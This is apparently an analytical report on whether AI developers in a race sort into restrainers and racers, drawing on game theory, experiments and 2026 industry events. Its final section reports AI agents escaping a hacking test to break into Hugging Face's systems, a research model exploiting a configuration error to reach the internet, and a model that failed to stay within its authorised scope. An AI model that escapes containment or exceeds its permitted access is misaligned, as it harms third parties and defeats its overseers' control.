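| Best response, one player at a time | The payoff rule and others' current choices | Exactly one cooperator, chosen by the order of early turns |
| Best response, all at once | The same | Everyone alternates between cooperating and defecting, unless exactly one cooperates at the start |
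| Strict aspiration learning, target 0.4 | Own payoff and the target | At least one cooperator |
| Strict aspiration learning, target 0.95 | Own payoff and the target | One cooperator most of the time, with the job passing around at random |
| Reinforcement learning | Own payoffs | In the long run, one settled cooperator |
| Stochastic fictitious play | The payoff rule and others' past choices | In the long run, one player who nearly always cooperates |
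| Imitation within six separate populations, one for each role | Behaviour and payoffs of others in the same role | One role whose holders all cooperate |

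## Experiments with people and microbes

Experiments can show which of these learning rules comes closest to how people behave. The average share of cooperators is the easiest to measure, but telling randomisers from players with settled roles also requires tracking each individual's choices over time.

### Twelve people in one population

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had students play a hawk-dove game in continuous time. Seven of the eight sessions had 12 players, and one had 10. During a two-minute period, players could switch actions whenever they liked, and their screens immediately showed how payoffs changed. The actions had the neutral names A and B.

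When two doves met, each earned 9, and when two hawks met, neither earned anything. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove 3. Doves are the cooperators, and the two-player formula gives a stable mix of one-third doves and two-thirds hawks.

In ten of the twenty periods, each player faced all the others at once and earned the average payoff from these pairings. The computer assigned the first actions at random, so about half of the players started as hawks. Within seconds the share of hawks rose to about two-thirds and stayed close to that level. A fitted trend reaches 69 percent at the end of a period.

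In the drivers' game, imitation would have eliminated cooperation in a one-group case like this one. Here it would not, because each hawk benefits from a given dove's restraint in only one of its eleven pairings. A lone dove among eleven hawks earns 3, while each hawk earns 1.36 on average.

Imitation would still lead to slightly more hawks than best response. With 12 players, the only split where nobody gains by switching is eight hawks and four doves. At that split, hawks earn 5.45 and doves earn 4.64, so a dove who copies better earners would become a hawk, and would then earn only 4.09. Hawks and doves earn the same when there are nine hawks, or 75 percent. The observed 69 percent is closer to the best-response prediction of 67 percent, even though the screen showed opponents' average earnings. But the two predictions differ by only one player, so this is weak evidence about how people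 learned.

The students did not all randomise in the same proportions. Oprea and colleagues report that many specialised in one action. At any moment only about 60 percent were using the action that paid more, but the two actions paid almost the same, so the students had little reason to switch.

Shorter experiments had given less precise results. In a study by Friedman (1996), which Oprea and colleagues summarise, players had only 10 to 16 rounds of each game. Play came within two players of the predicted mix in almost seven-eighths of the cases with one population, but within one player in fewer than a third.

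### Two groups that take opposite roles

In the other ten periods, the computer divided the same players into two groups, and each player faced only members of the other group. Nobody was told about the change, and the payoffs and the display stayed the same. In theory, this makes the two-thirds mix unstable, and one group should end up all hawks and the other all doves.

The table compares predictions with estimates for the end of a period. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone earns the same.

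| Measure | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Difference in hawk share between the groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

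(The groups had no meaning in the one-population periods, but small groups differ by chance, which explains the predicted 21 points.)

The groups clearly moved apart, although not completely. The same people separated under one kind of matching but not the other, whichever came first, so the separation was caused by who met whom and not by a few aggressive players who happened to be in the same group. The groups separated even though the result was unfair, with a dove facing only hawks earning 3 and a hawk facing only doves earning 15.

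The payoffs may explain why the hawk groups came closer to the prediction than the dove groups. A hawk facing doves would lose 6 by switching, but a dove facing hawks would lose only 3, so a dove who holds out for the better role gives up less. Oprea and colleagues also saw a sharp early rise in hawk play in both groups, which they interpret as a possible vendetta that faded over the period.

Which group became the hawks depended partly on history. In 20 periods, the random first actions clearly reversed the groups' previous roles, and the reversal lasted in 11 of them. In 19 other periods, the first actions matched the previous roles, which then survived in 17. In the 19 periods where the first actions did not clearly favour either outcome, the old roles returned in 16. A convention can therefore survive some disturbance even if nobody has agreed to it.

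When two groups interact, their members usually also meet others from their own group. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, combined matching within and between groups. Each player's payoff was a weighted average of the results against their own group and the other group, with weight κ on the other group. Players had to use the same action against both.

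With the same payoffs as before, the replicator equation predicts two-thirds hawks in both groups if κ is below 1/2, and complete separation if κ is above 2/3. Between these values, one group should consist entirely of hawks while the other stays mixed. At κ = 0.6, for example, one-sixth of the mixed group should be hawks.

Each of six sessions had 24 players in two groups of 12. Everyone played at six values of κ for 210 seconds each, and the computer formed new groups every time. The table gives the difference in hawk share between the groups, averaged over the last minute.

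| Weight κ on the other group | Predicted difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.15 in three sessions, and 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 in one session, 0.70 to 0.95 in the others |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The change from mixing to separation occurred roughly where the theory predicts, but more gradually, and it varied between sessions. At κ = 1, the groups separated more fully than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because they had more time.

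There were also fewer hawks than predicted wherever the theory gives a mix. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, attribute both the shortage of hawks and the incomplete separation to noise in people's choices. Random choices pull the share of hawks towards one-half, so they lower a predicted share of two-thirds and keep separated groups from reaching 0 or 1.

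Benndorf and colleagues suggest that the separation may also have been incomplete because some players in the dove group saw that they were about to get the worse role and tried to reverse the roles. At κ = 1, almost 20 percent of the dove group still played hawk in several sessions, while at least 96 percent of the hawk group played hawk in every session. Noise could also produce this pattern, because a mistake lowers a dove's payoff less than a hawk's. But at κ = 0.8 the groups swapped roles several times in some sessions, which looks more like a contest than noise.

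A later study by Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) used 48 variants of coupled games. The results again largely confirmed the theory, but with systematic deviations.

AI developers might form two such groups if, for example, companies in two countries mainly imitated others in their own country. If each country had three companies and every company competed equally with the other five, three of each company's five rivals would be abroad. That makes κ equal to 0.6, the value at which the experimental sessions differed most. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect companies in one country to show restraint while those in the other race. They also involved much larger groups, in which nobody could follow what a particular opponent did.

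### Pairs in which half the choices were cooperative

Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, used the two drivers' payoffs directly. Half of 96 students in Lausanne played the snowdrift game and the other half played the prisoner's dilemma, all in pairs. Each student kept the same partner for 12 rounds, without knowing who the partner was or when the game would end. In the snowdrift game b was 300 and c was 200, which gives a stable mix of 50 percent cooperators.

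In the snowdrift game, players cooperated in 48 percent of their choices, close to the prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated in 29 percent, although the prediction for a single round is zero. In both games cooperation was highest in the first round and then stayed roughly steady.

The close match in the snowdrift game is less informative than it looks, because half of the choices would also be cooperative if one player in each pair always shovelled, if partners took turns, or if everyone tossed a coin without thinking about the payoffs.

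The earnings help to distinguish these possibilities. A pair earns 400 in a round if either partner shovels and nothing otherwise, so partners who took turns or had settled roles would average 200 each per round. The reported totals work out to about 145, which means nobody shovelled in about 27 percent of rounds. That is the rate expected if each partner independently cooperated 48 percent of the time. On average, the pairs divided the job no better than people who ignored their partners, though some pairs may have coordinated well and others badly.

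Individual players did react to their partners. Kümmerli and colleagues sorted players by what they did after defecting against a cooperator. Twelve of the 48 snowdrift players usually cooperated in the next round, as in tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move. Seventeen usually defected again, as in Pavlov, which repeats whatever has just worked. The other 19 fitted neither pattern. Players with either strategy earned more than the rest. But the test cannot distinguish a Pavlov player from one who has settled into defecting, because both keep defecting while the partner cooperates.

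The prizes may have discouraged players from settling into roles. Only the four players with the highest totals in each game won money, between 10 and 40 Swiss francs. A player who always shovelled for a free-rider would have earned 1,200 over the 12 rounds, well below the average of about 1,740, leaving no realistic chance of a prize. A company whose investors care mainly about its rank among competitors might be just as unwilling to become the regular restrainer. Twelve rounds may also have been too few for roles to form, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

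### Six people who could watch one another

Settled roles did appear in the market entry experiment of Duffy and Hopkins, where the same six people met for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8, while entering paid $10.20 to a sole entrant and $2 less for each additional entrant. Two people could enter and earn $8.20 each, but a third would bring all three down to $6.20. Each player would enter with probability 0.22 if everybody randomised in the same way, whereas two would always enter and four never would if the players sorted into roles.

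There were three sessions under each of three conditions:

- With limited information, players saw only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing with other people.
- With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many had entered.
- With full information, they also saw what each of the other five had done.

In all three conditions, the average number of entrants was close to the equilibrium range long before individuals' choices had stabilized, as learning theory predicts.

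Complete sorting occurred only with full information. One group stayed sorted from round 54 and another from round 85, while the third was sorted only from round 63 to round 69. With limited information, most players were close to a fixed choice by the last ten rounds, but some in every group still varied. Groups with aggregate information were furthest from sorting, and one still averaged three entrants a round at the end.

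Neither reinforcement learning nor stochastic fictitious play predicts any benefit from seeing individual choices, since neither rule uses that information. Duffy and Hopkins suggest that players wanted to become known as entrants so that others would stay out. When everyone could see who had entered, people who had just entered were usually more likely to enter again. With only three groups per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

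In the group that sorted first, three people fought over the two places. Between rounds 31 and 40 they averaged $6.20 a round, $1.80 less than they could have earned by staying out. Winning a place was worth 20 cents a round, so recovering the loss from those ten rounds would have taken 90 more, and only 60 remained. The students were paid for four randomly chosen rounds, so the actual sums were small. There was no other clear fight of this kind, and no group took turns at being the sole entrant, which would have earned the players more in total.

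This is the experiment with people that most resembles a small AI industry, because its full-information groups had six players who met repeatedly and could see who had done what. The groups needed more than 50 rounds to sort into roles, and companies make few major decisions. But companies can talk to each other, which the students could not, so they might settle on roles sooner.

Players in the experiment's two roles also earned almost the same. A lone shoveller may earn only half as much as everyone else, so players have much more reason to resist that role and may leave the road blocked for a while, hoping somebody else gives in. The hawk-dove experiments show that roles can form despite very unequal payoffs, but in those experiments a whole group shared the worse role. None of these studies shows whether one member of a small group would accept the worse role alone.

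Players may also be able to punish those who leave the job to others. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, compared mild and severe punishment in snowdrift experiments with people. Severe punishment was not necessarily more effective, even when both cost the punisher the same. It had a clear advantage only when cooperation was very unlikely without punishment. If a restrainer gains by acting even when nobody else does, a mild penalty for racing might work as well as a harsh one.

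None of these experiments tests the prediction that the share of cooperators falls as groups grow, because none compares different group sizes under the same payoffs. Comparing one experiment with another cannot test it either, since their payoffs differ too. According to Oprea and colleagues, Friedman found that behaviour at odds with evolutionary theory was more likely in populations of fewer than six players. He called some of this behaviour "Kantian", presumably because players chose what they would want everybody to choose. An industry with four or five leading developers would be below that six-player threshold.

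### Yeast that shares its sugar

Microbes allow a more literal test, because their behaviours spread by reproduction. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, studied baker's yeast growing on sucrose. Yeast must split sucrose with the enzyme invertase, which works just outside the cell membrane. About 99 percent of the resulting simple sugars drift away and can feed other cells. The cooperators were ordinary cells that make the enzyme, and the defectors were a mutant strain that does not.

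The experimenters mixed the two strains in different proportions and followed their shares as the cultures grew. Defectors increased when rare, and cooperators did too over a wide range of conditions. Cultures that started with very different shares therefore moved towards the same mix. Making cooperation a greater disadvantage to growth lowered the cooperators' share, as the model predicts. Adding glucose, which defectors can use without help, also lowered it.

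The cells in a well-stirred culture share one pool of sugar, much like six players in one group. Cooperators survive there because each keeps about 1 percent of the sugar it produces, and even a little sugar helps a starving cell a lot.

Suppose, for example, that growth is proportional to the square root of the sugar a cell gets, and that both equal 1 when every cell cooperates, before subtracting the growth lost to making the enzyme. A lone cooperator gets 0.01 of the sugar but grows at 0.1, while the defectors around it hardly grow at all. When nearly every cell cooperates, the 1 percent that a cell keeps for itself adds only 0.005 to its growth. If making the enzyme reduces growth by 0.02, cooperators do better than defectors when rare and worse when common, and the mix settles at about 6 percent cooperators. Halving that reduction raises their share to about 25 percent.

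The yeast experiment cannot show whether individuals would learn settled roles, because each strain inherits its ability or inability to make the enzyme. But it does suggest an exception to the earlier result that imitation eliminates cooperation when everybody plays in one group. If a restrainer kept some of the benefit for itself, perhaps because cautious customers preferred its products, restraint could survive even among companies that copy whoever is doing best. This private benefit would have to exceed what the restrainer loses by holding back, at least while restrainers are rare.

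## Evolutionary models of AI races, tested on people and language models

None of the experiments discussed so far used payoffs meant to describe an AI race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) proposed a game with such payoffs and worked out which behaviours would spread under them. Two experiments from 2026, one with people and one with language models, use versions of this game. It was not designed as a snowdrift game, so we have to check whether its payoffs produce a stable mix of restrainers and racers.

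### Restrainers and racers in the model

Two developers compete to finish W development steps. A restrainer follows safety procedures, which cost it c per round, and completes one step per round. A racer skips them, pays nothing and completes s steps per round (s > 1). In every round the two divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, and developers that tie split it. A racer also has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

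The letters b and c have different meanings here than in the drivers' game, and b is now revenue that the developers take from each other.

A racer may also be caught, with a fixed probability in each round. It then earns nothing in that round, and a restrainer competing with it takes the whole market. If this detection probability is zero, the average payoffs per round are

R = B/(2W) + b/2 − c (restrainer against restrainer),

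S = b/(s + 1) − c (restrainer against racer),

T = sB/W + sb/(s + 1) (racer against restrainer),

P = sB/(2W) + b/2 (racer against racer).

T and P must still be multiplied by 1 − p_r, the chance of avoiding a setback. The prize is worth more per round when someone races, because the race then ends after only W/s rounds. The table uses b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000, as do many of Han and colleagues' figures.

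| Payoff per round, before risk | Short race, W = 100 | Long race, W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 51 | 1.0 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| T | 152.4 | 2.4 |
| P | 77 | 2.0 |

Nearly all the money in the short race comes from the prize, which a restrainer can't win against a racer, but the prize hardly matters in the long race.

Han and colleagues include a third strategy, Conditionally Safe, which restrains in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. They simulate 100 players who meet in pairs and imitate each other by the Fermi rule. They work in the small-mutation limit, where all players use the same strategy nearly all the time.

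### Short races and long races

In short races, which Han and colleagues call the early regime, a population of restrainers earns more than a population of racers if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 in the example. But imitation favours restraint only if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Between these values, players learn to race although all of them would earn more by restraining. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range. Below 0.33 they would let developers race, because racing gives a higher average payoff. That average doesn't include harm to anyone other than the developers.

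For long races (the late regime), they report the opposite dilemma. Without detection, their formulas give Conditionally Safe players an advantage over racers once p_r exceeds 0.25, although a population of racers would earn more up to p_r = 0.5. They conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

This conclusion depends on the assumption in the payoff matrix that a Conditionally Safe developer never risks a setback, even though it works unsafely from the second round on when it faces a racer. If it bore the same risk as the racer, the 0.25 would become 0.5, and this dilemma would disappear in the case without detection.

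The supplement extends the model to races among N developers. In short races, imitation then favours restraint only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(N H_N s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 in pairs to 0.88 in groups of three and 0.94 in groups of five, while the level of risk above which everybody would be better off restraining stays at 0.33. Larger groups do worse because a single racer takes the prize from all the restrainers, whereas in the drivers' game one cooperator is enough to secure the benefit for any number of defectors.

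When the prize outweighs everything else, a developer can gain from restraint only if all the others restrain too. The gain is negative if any of them race, so by the rule of signs there is no stable mix. Even at a risk of 95 percent, a large population playing in groups of five reaches full restraint only if about 66 percent restrain at the start, compared with 8 percent when it plays in pairs.

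### Checking the payoffs for a stable mix

The following derivation is this report's own, not Han and colleagues'. It shows whether developers who always restrain and developers who always race can coexist in a large population when detection is zero.

Each type must do better than the other when it is rare. A lone restrainer among racers needs S > (1 − p_r)P, and a lone racer among restrainers needs (1 − p_r)T > R. Together these conditions put 1 − p_r between R/T and S/P, which is possible only if ST is larger than RP. But substituting the payoffs gives

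RP − ST = sB²/(4W²) + bB(s − 1)²/(4W(s + 1)) + b²(s − 1)²/(4(s + 1)²) + csB/(2W) + bc(s − 1)/(2(s + 1)).

When s is at least 1, no term on the right is negative, and the first is always positive. ST is therefore always smaller than RP, so no level of risk produces snowdrift payoffs. In the example's short race, RP is 3,927 and ST is 91.

With these payoffs, a population of all restrainers and a population of all racers are both stable over a range of risk. Within that range, where a population starts determines which of the two it becomes. In the example, the range runs from 0.67 to 0.99 in the short race and from 0.58 to 0.70 in the long one. Racing always wins below the range, and restraint always wins above it.

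The derivation assumes two fixed strategies, played in pairs, without detection. Relaxing any of these assumptions, or changing the rule for awarding the prize, can bring back a stable mix.

- **Detection.** Suppose that racers in the long race are caught in half of all rounds. R, S, T and P become 1, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.5, and a stable mix exists as long as p_r is below 1/6. With no risk of a setback, 60 percent restrain. A restrainer gains from meeting a racer because it takes the whole market whenever the racer is caught.
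- **Conditional players.** In the long race without detection, Conditionally Safe players and racers coexist whenever p_r is below 0.5, and the Conditionally Safe share is 2p_r. This mix relies on the exemption from risk described above.
- **Five developers.** With N = 5, b = 6, c = 0.1, s = 1.5, B/W = 8 and p_r = 0.8, about 11 percent restrain in the stable mix. Five racers would have to split the prize, so a lone restrainer gives up little and avoids a large risk.
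- **The prize after a setback.** In the model, the prize is lost if the racer about to win it has a setback. If a surviving rival could win it instead, the short race would have a stable mix for p_r between about 0.54 and 0.67. At p_r = 0.6, about 54 percent would restrain and wait for racers to fail.

Calculations in the small-mutation limit miss such mixes. In the detection example with no setback risk and only restrainers and racers, they give a population of 100 that is all restrainers 63 percent of the time and all racers the rest of the time, instead of a lasting mix with 60 percent restrainers.

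Restrainers don't make the race safer for anyone else in any of these cases. They benefit because they avoid a private risk, or because racers get caught or fail. This mix of restrainers and racers could persist in an industry without reducing the danger for everyone, unlike in the snowdrift game, where a lone shoveller clears the road for all.

Han and colleagues describe their model as a baseline, needed because data on the race are lacking. They note that unsafe work might delay the finish, for example by damaging trust in AI, and that general AI may require several separate races. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists how firms, users and regulators influence each other as an open research question.

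### People racing in pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the two-developer race online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each participant played one of two competing companies and chose in every round between safe work, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved it 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were those of the long race in the table above, but a prize of 100 went to whoever was ahead at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

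Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything. A player's chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe work.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they raced. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe work 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later.

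The lack of a difference is surprising given the payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate the expected totals for players who never change their behaviour. Two restrainers earn 59 each, and a restrainer facing a racer earns 5.4. Before accounting for risk, a racer earns 121.6 against a restrainer and 68 against another racer. Everyone restraining and everyone racing are therefore both stable outcomes when the maximum risk is between 0.515 and 0.921, a range that includes both original treatments.

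But with the payoffs at 60 percent risk, restraint spreads only if more than 68 percent of the population already restrain, while at 90 percent risk, 3 percent is enough. If people had learned by imitating successful players over many races, the two treatments should have ended with very different levels of restraint.

These two strategies have no stable mix at either risk level, so the steady 56 percent is not evidence of one. A population can show intermediate behaviour for other reasons, such as noisy or conditional choices.

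In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe work more than doubled if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. The effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance in their preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own overall level of racing. People who raced in the first round also tended to race more in later rounds.

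The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had worked safely, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe work. This effect is barely significant when the analysis accounts for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had raced against a safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead raced more.

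These results led Fernández Domingos and Han to an evolutionary model with four strategies: always restrain, always race, start safely and then copy the rival, or start unsafely and then copy the rival. They note that earlier models, including that of Han and colleagues and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), often left out the strategy of starting unsafely and then copying. Always restraining is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can race once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk. At 10 and 60 percent risk, players start by racing in every equilibrium. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for players to start safely and then copy.

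At 90 percent, a player who starts safely against a constant racer stays half a step behind, avoids the setback and earns 16.6 on average, compared with 6.8 for each of two constant racers. As in a snowdrift game, a player does better by leaving the dangerous role to the rival. But the player holds back only once and then races just as hard, so this does not reduce the racing.

The model fits the data best when its players respond only weakly to payoffs and often try strategies at random. When they respond strongly, the model predicts almost no unsafe work at 90 percent risk, far below the 56 percent that people chose. The good fit is therefore only weak evidence about whether payoffs drove people's behaviour.

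Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the race was short and stylised, that most of their findings were exploratory, and that their regressions do not isolate causes. The risk was also private, so one player's restraint did not protect the others. The experiment therefore cannot show how people behave when one company's restraint lowers the danger for all.

### Language models in races of two to five

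Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models and extended it to as many as five companies. In races of three to five companies, the overall rate of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of competitors. The pattern varied by model and with the personality that the prompt assigned to each company's executive.

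This result is compatible with the prediction that restrainers become rarer in larger groups, because the payoffs changed along with group size. Pham and colleagues kept the market at 4 per round and each company's cost of safety at 1, regardless of the number of companies. If everyone works safely, each company earns 1 per round in a pair, 0.33 in a group of three and nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 in a group of five.

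A company that always restrains while all the others race earns nothing per round in a group of three, and loses money in larger groups. If it raced too, it would earn at least zero on average, whatever the risk of a setback. Restraint is therefore never the better choice in groups of three or more when all the others race, whereas in a snowdrift game it would have to be.

The language models also may not have understood the game. Before interpreting any choices, Pham and colleagues tested the models' understanding and found that a model could recall the rules well but still be poor at tracking the state of the race and calculating expected payoffs. Supplying correct arithmetic or relabelling the two actions could change later choices, even though the game was the same.

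Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. They also warn against treating a model's choice of "safe" in the game as a measure of how safe the model is in general. Another reason the experiment is weak evidence about AI companies is that people make the companies' decisions.

### Catastrophes that hit everyone

In the models so far, setbacks mostly hurt the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues' supplement includes the case where a disaster hurts restrainers too. In their payoffs, this gives restrainers less reason to prevent a disaster, though one might expect it to give them more.

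When the risk is fully shared, a restrainer facing a racer loses everything if the racer has a setback. The restrainer's expected payoff falls from S to (1 − p_r)S, while two racers still earn (1 − p_r)P each. One racer creates the full risk, so restraint by the other player does not reduce it. Without detection, S is always smaller than P, so racing is the better reply to a racer whenever p_r is below 1.

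A shared catastrophe can create snowdrift payoffs only if one developer's restraint lowers the danger, and lowers it most when few others restrain. Suppose instead that each racer independently causes a disaster with probability 0.1, and that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If racing raises a developer's payoff by 5 percent when no disaster happens, restraining is better, since 1.05 × 0.9 is less than 1. If it raises the payoff by 20 percent, racing is better. The better choice doesn't depend on how many others race, because their risks reduce both payoffs in the same proportion. Developers with identical payoffs would therefore all make the same choice, leaving no mix of restrainers and racers.

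Several models of shared catastrophe predict that all competitors will race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors choose how much safety to provide and a disaster leaves all of them with nothing. Each still cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to delay or deploy.

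*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both speed and risk. This, too, is an explanation of why firms race, and it does not show that one firm would gain by holding back while the others raced.

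In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find conditions under which a firm should slow down against a rival that always races. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is danger only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the danger does not fall as that firm gets further ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

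The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it is to race starting from equal capability and safety.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria among the two simple strategies |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and not too far ahead of safety research let it catch up, then advance at its speed. In the middle range, pacing is better for both firms than racing, but one firm can't bring it about just by slowing down. For example, with g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9 falls within it. A leader that slows down until a determined racer catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once.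 Above the upper limit, a leader that is level with safety research gains by slowing down for a while, even though its rival uses the time to close the gap.

This comes closer to the snowdrift condition than any of the other models, but it applies only to a firm with a lead. If the firms are level and one slows down, the other alone determines the danger, so the slower firm loses profit without reducing the danger. With more than two developers, the same reasoning would apply only to the leader, and only if no close competitor kept racing.

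In the pacing equilibrium, a leader may wait while its rival catches up, and then both move at the speed of safety research, so the firms don't split lastingly into one restrainer and one racer. Fudenberg and Koh also construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than by pacing, but only for some intermediate levels of hazard.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that start level and see each other's new models only after a delay. Both firms racing is then an equilibrium outcome at every level of hazard. Mutual pacing can also be an equilibrium, but at intermediate hazards it holds only if the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that breaks away build a larger lead before its rival notices.

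Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit. They note that firms that also considered the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

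## What AI developers have done, and which model assumptions they meet

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose a speed at every moment. Real AI developers don't publish their speed, but in 2026 several announced that they were holding something back, such as a training run or a finished model. Comparing the dates of these announcements with rivals' release dates gives a rough record of who restrained, who raced and when.

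### Holding back and releasing in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February, it dropped this pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). But from that month until June, it held back a new model, Mythos. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this wait had probably used up much of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

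In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the whole industry. They wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories.

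In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two causes: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed pacing outsiders could predict and verify.

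On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs came out for a slower pace within nine hours.

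Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later. He argued that each lab could slow its own work when safety required it, without waiting for a pact. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

On September 20, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic released two models during those 11 days, Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28. OpenAI also gave up its release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety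 tests, WSJ reports*, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

In the first full week of October, Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace agent. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* remarks that this did not look like a pause. Anthropic released two more models on November 9 and listed its shares on November 19. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the opinionated news blog Freedom Bunker, counts it as Google's fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October.

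On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable successors. A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared safety standards but announced no new delay.

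### Roles, switching and copying

Anthropic and OpenAI each acted as both restrainer and racer, holding back one thing and releasing another within weeks. OpenAI ended its pauses as soon as it was satisfied with its repairs. No comparable hold by Google or xAI appears in the year's news coverage, so they come closest to being steady racers. But a company can delay a model without telling anybody, as Meta did before Zuckerberg disclosed the delay.

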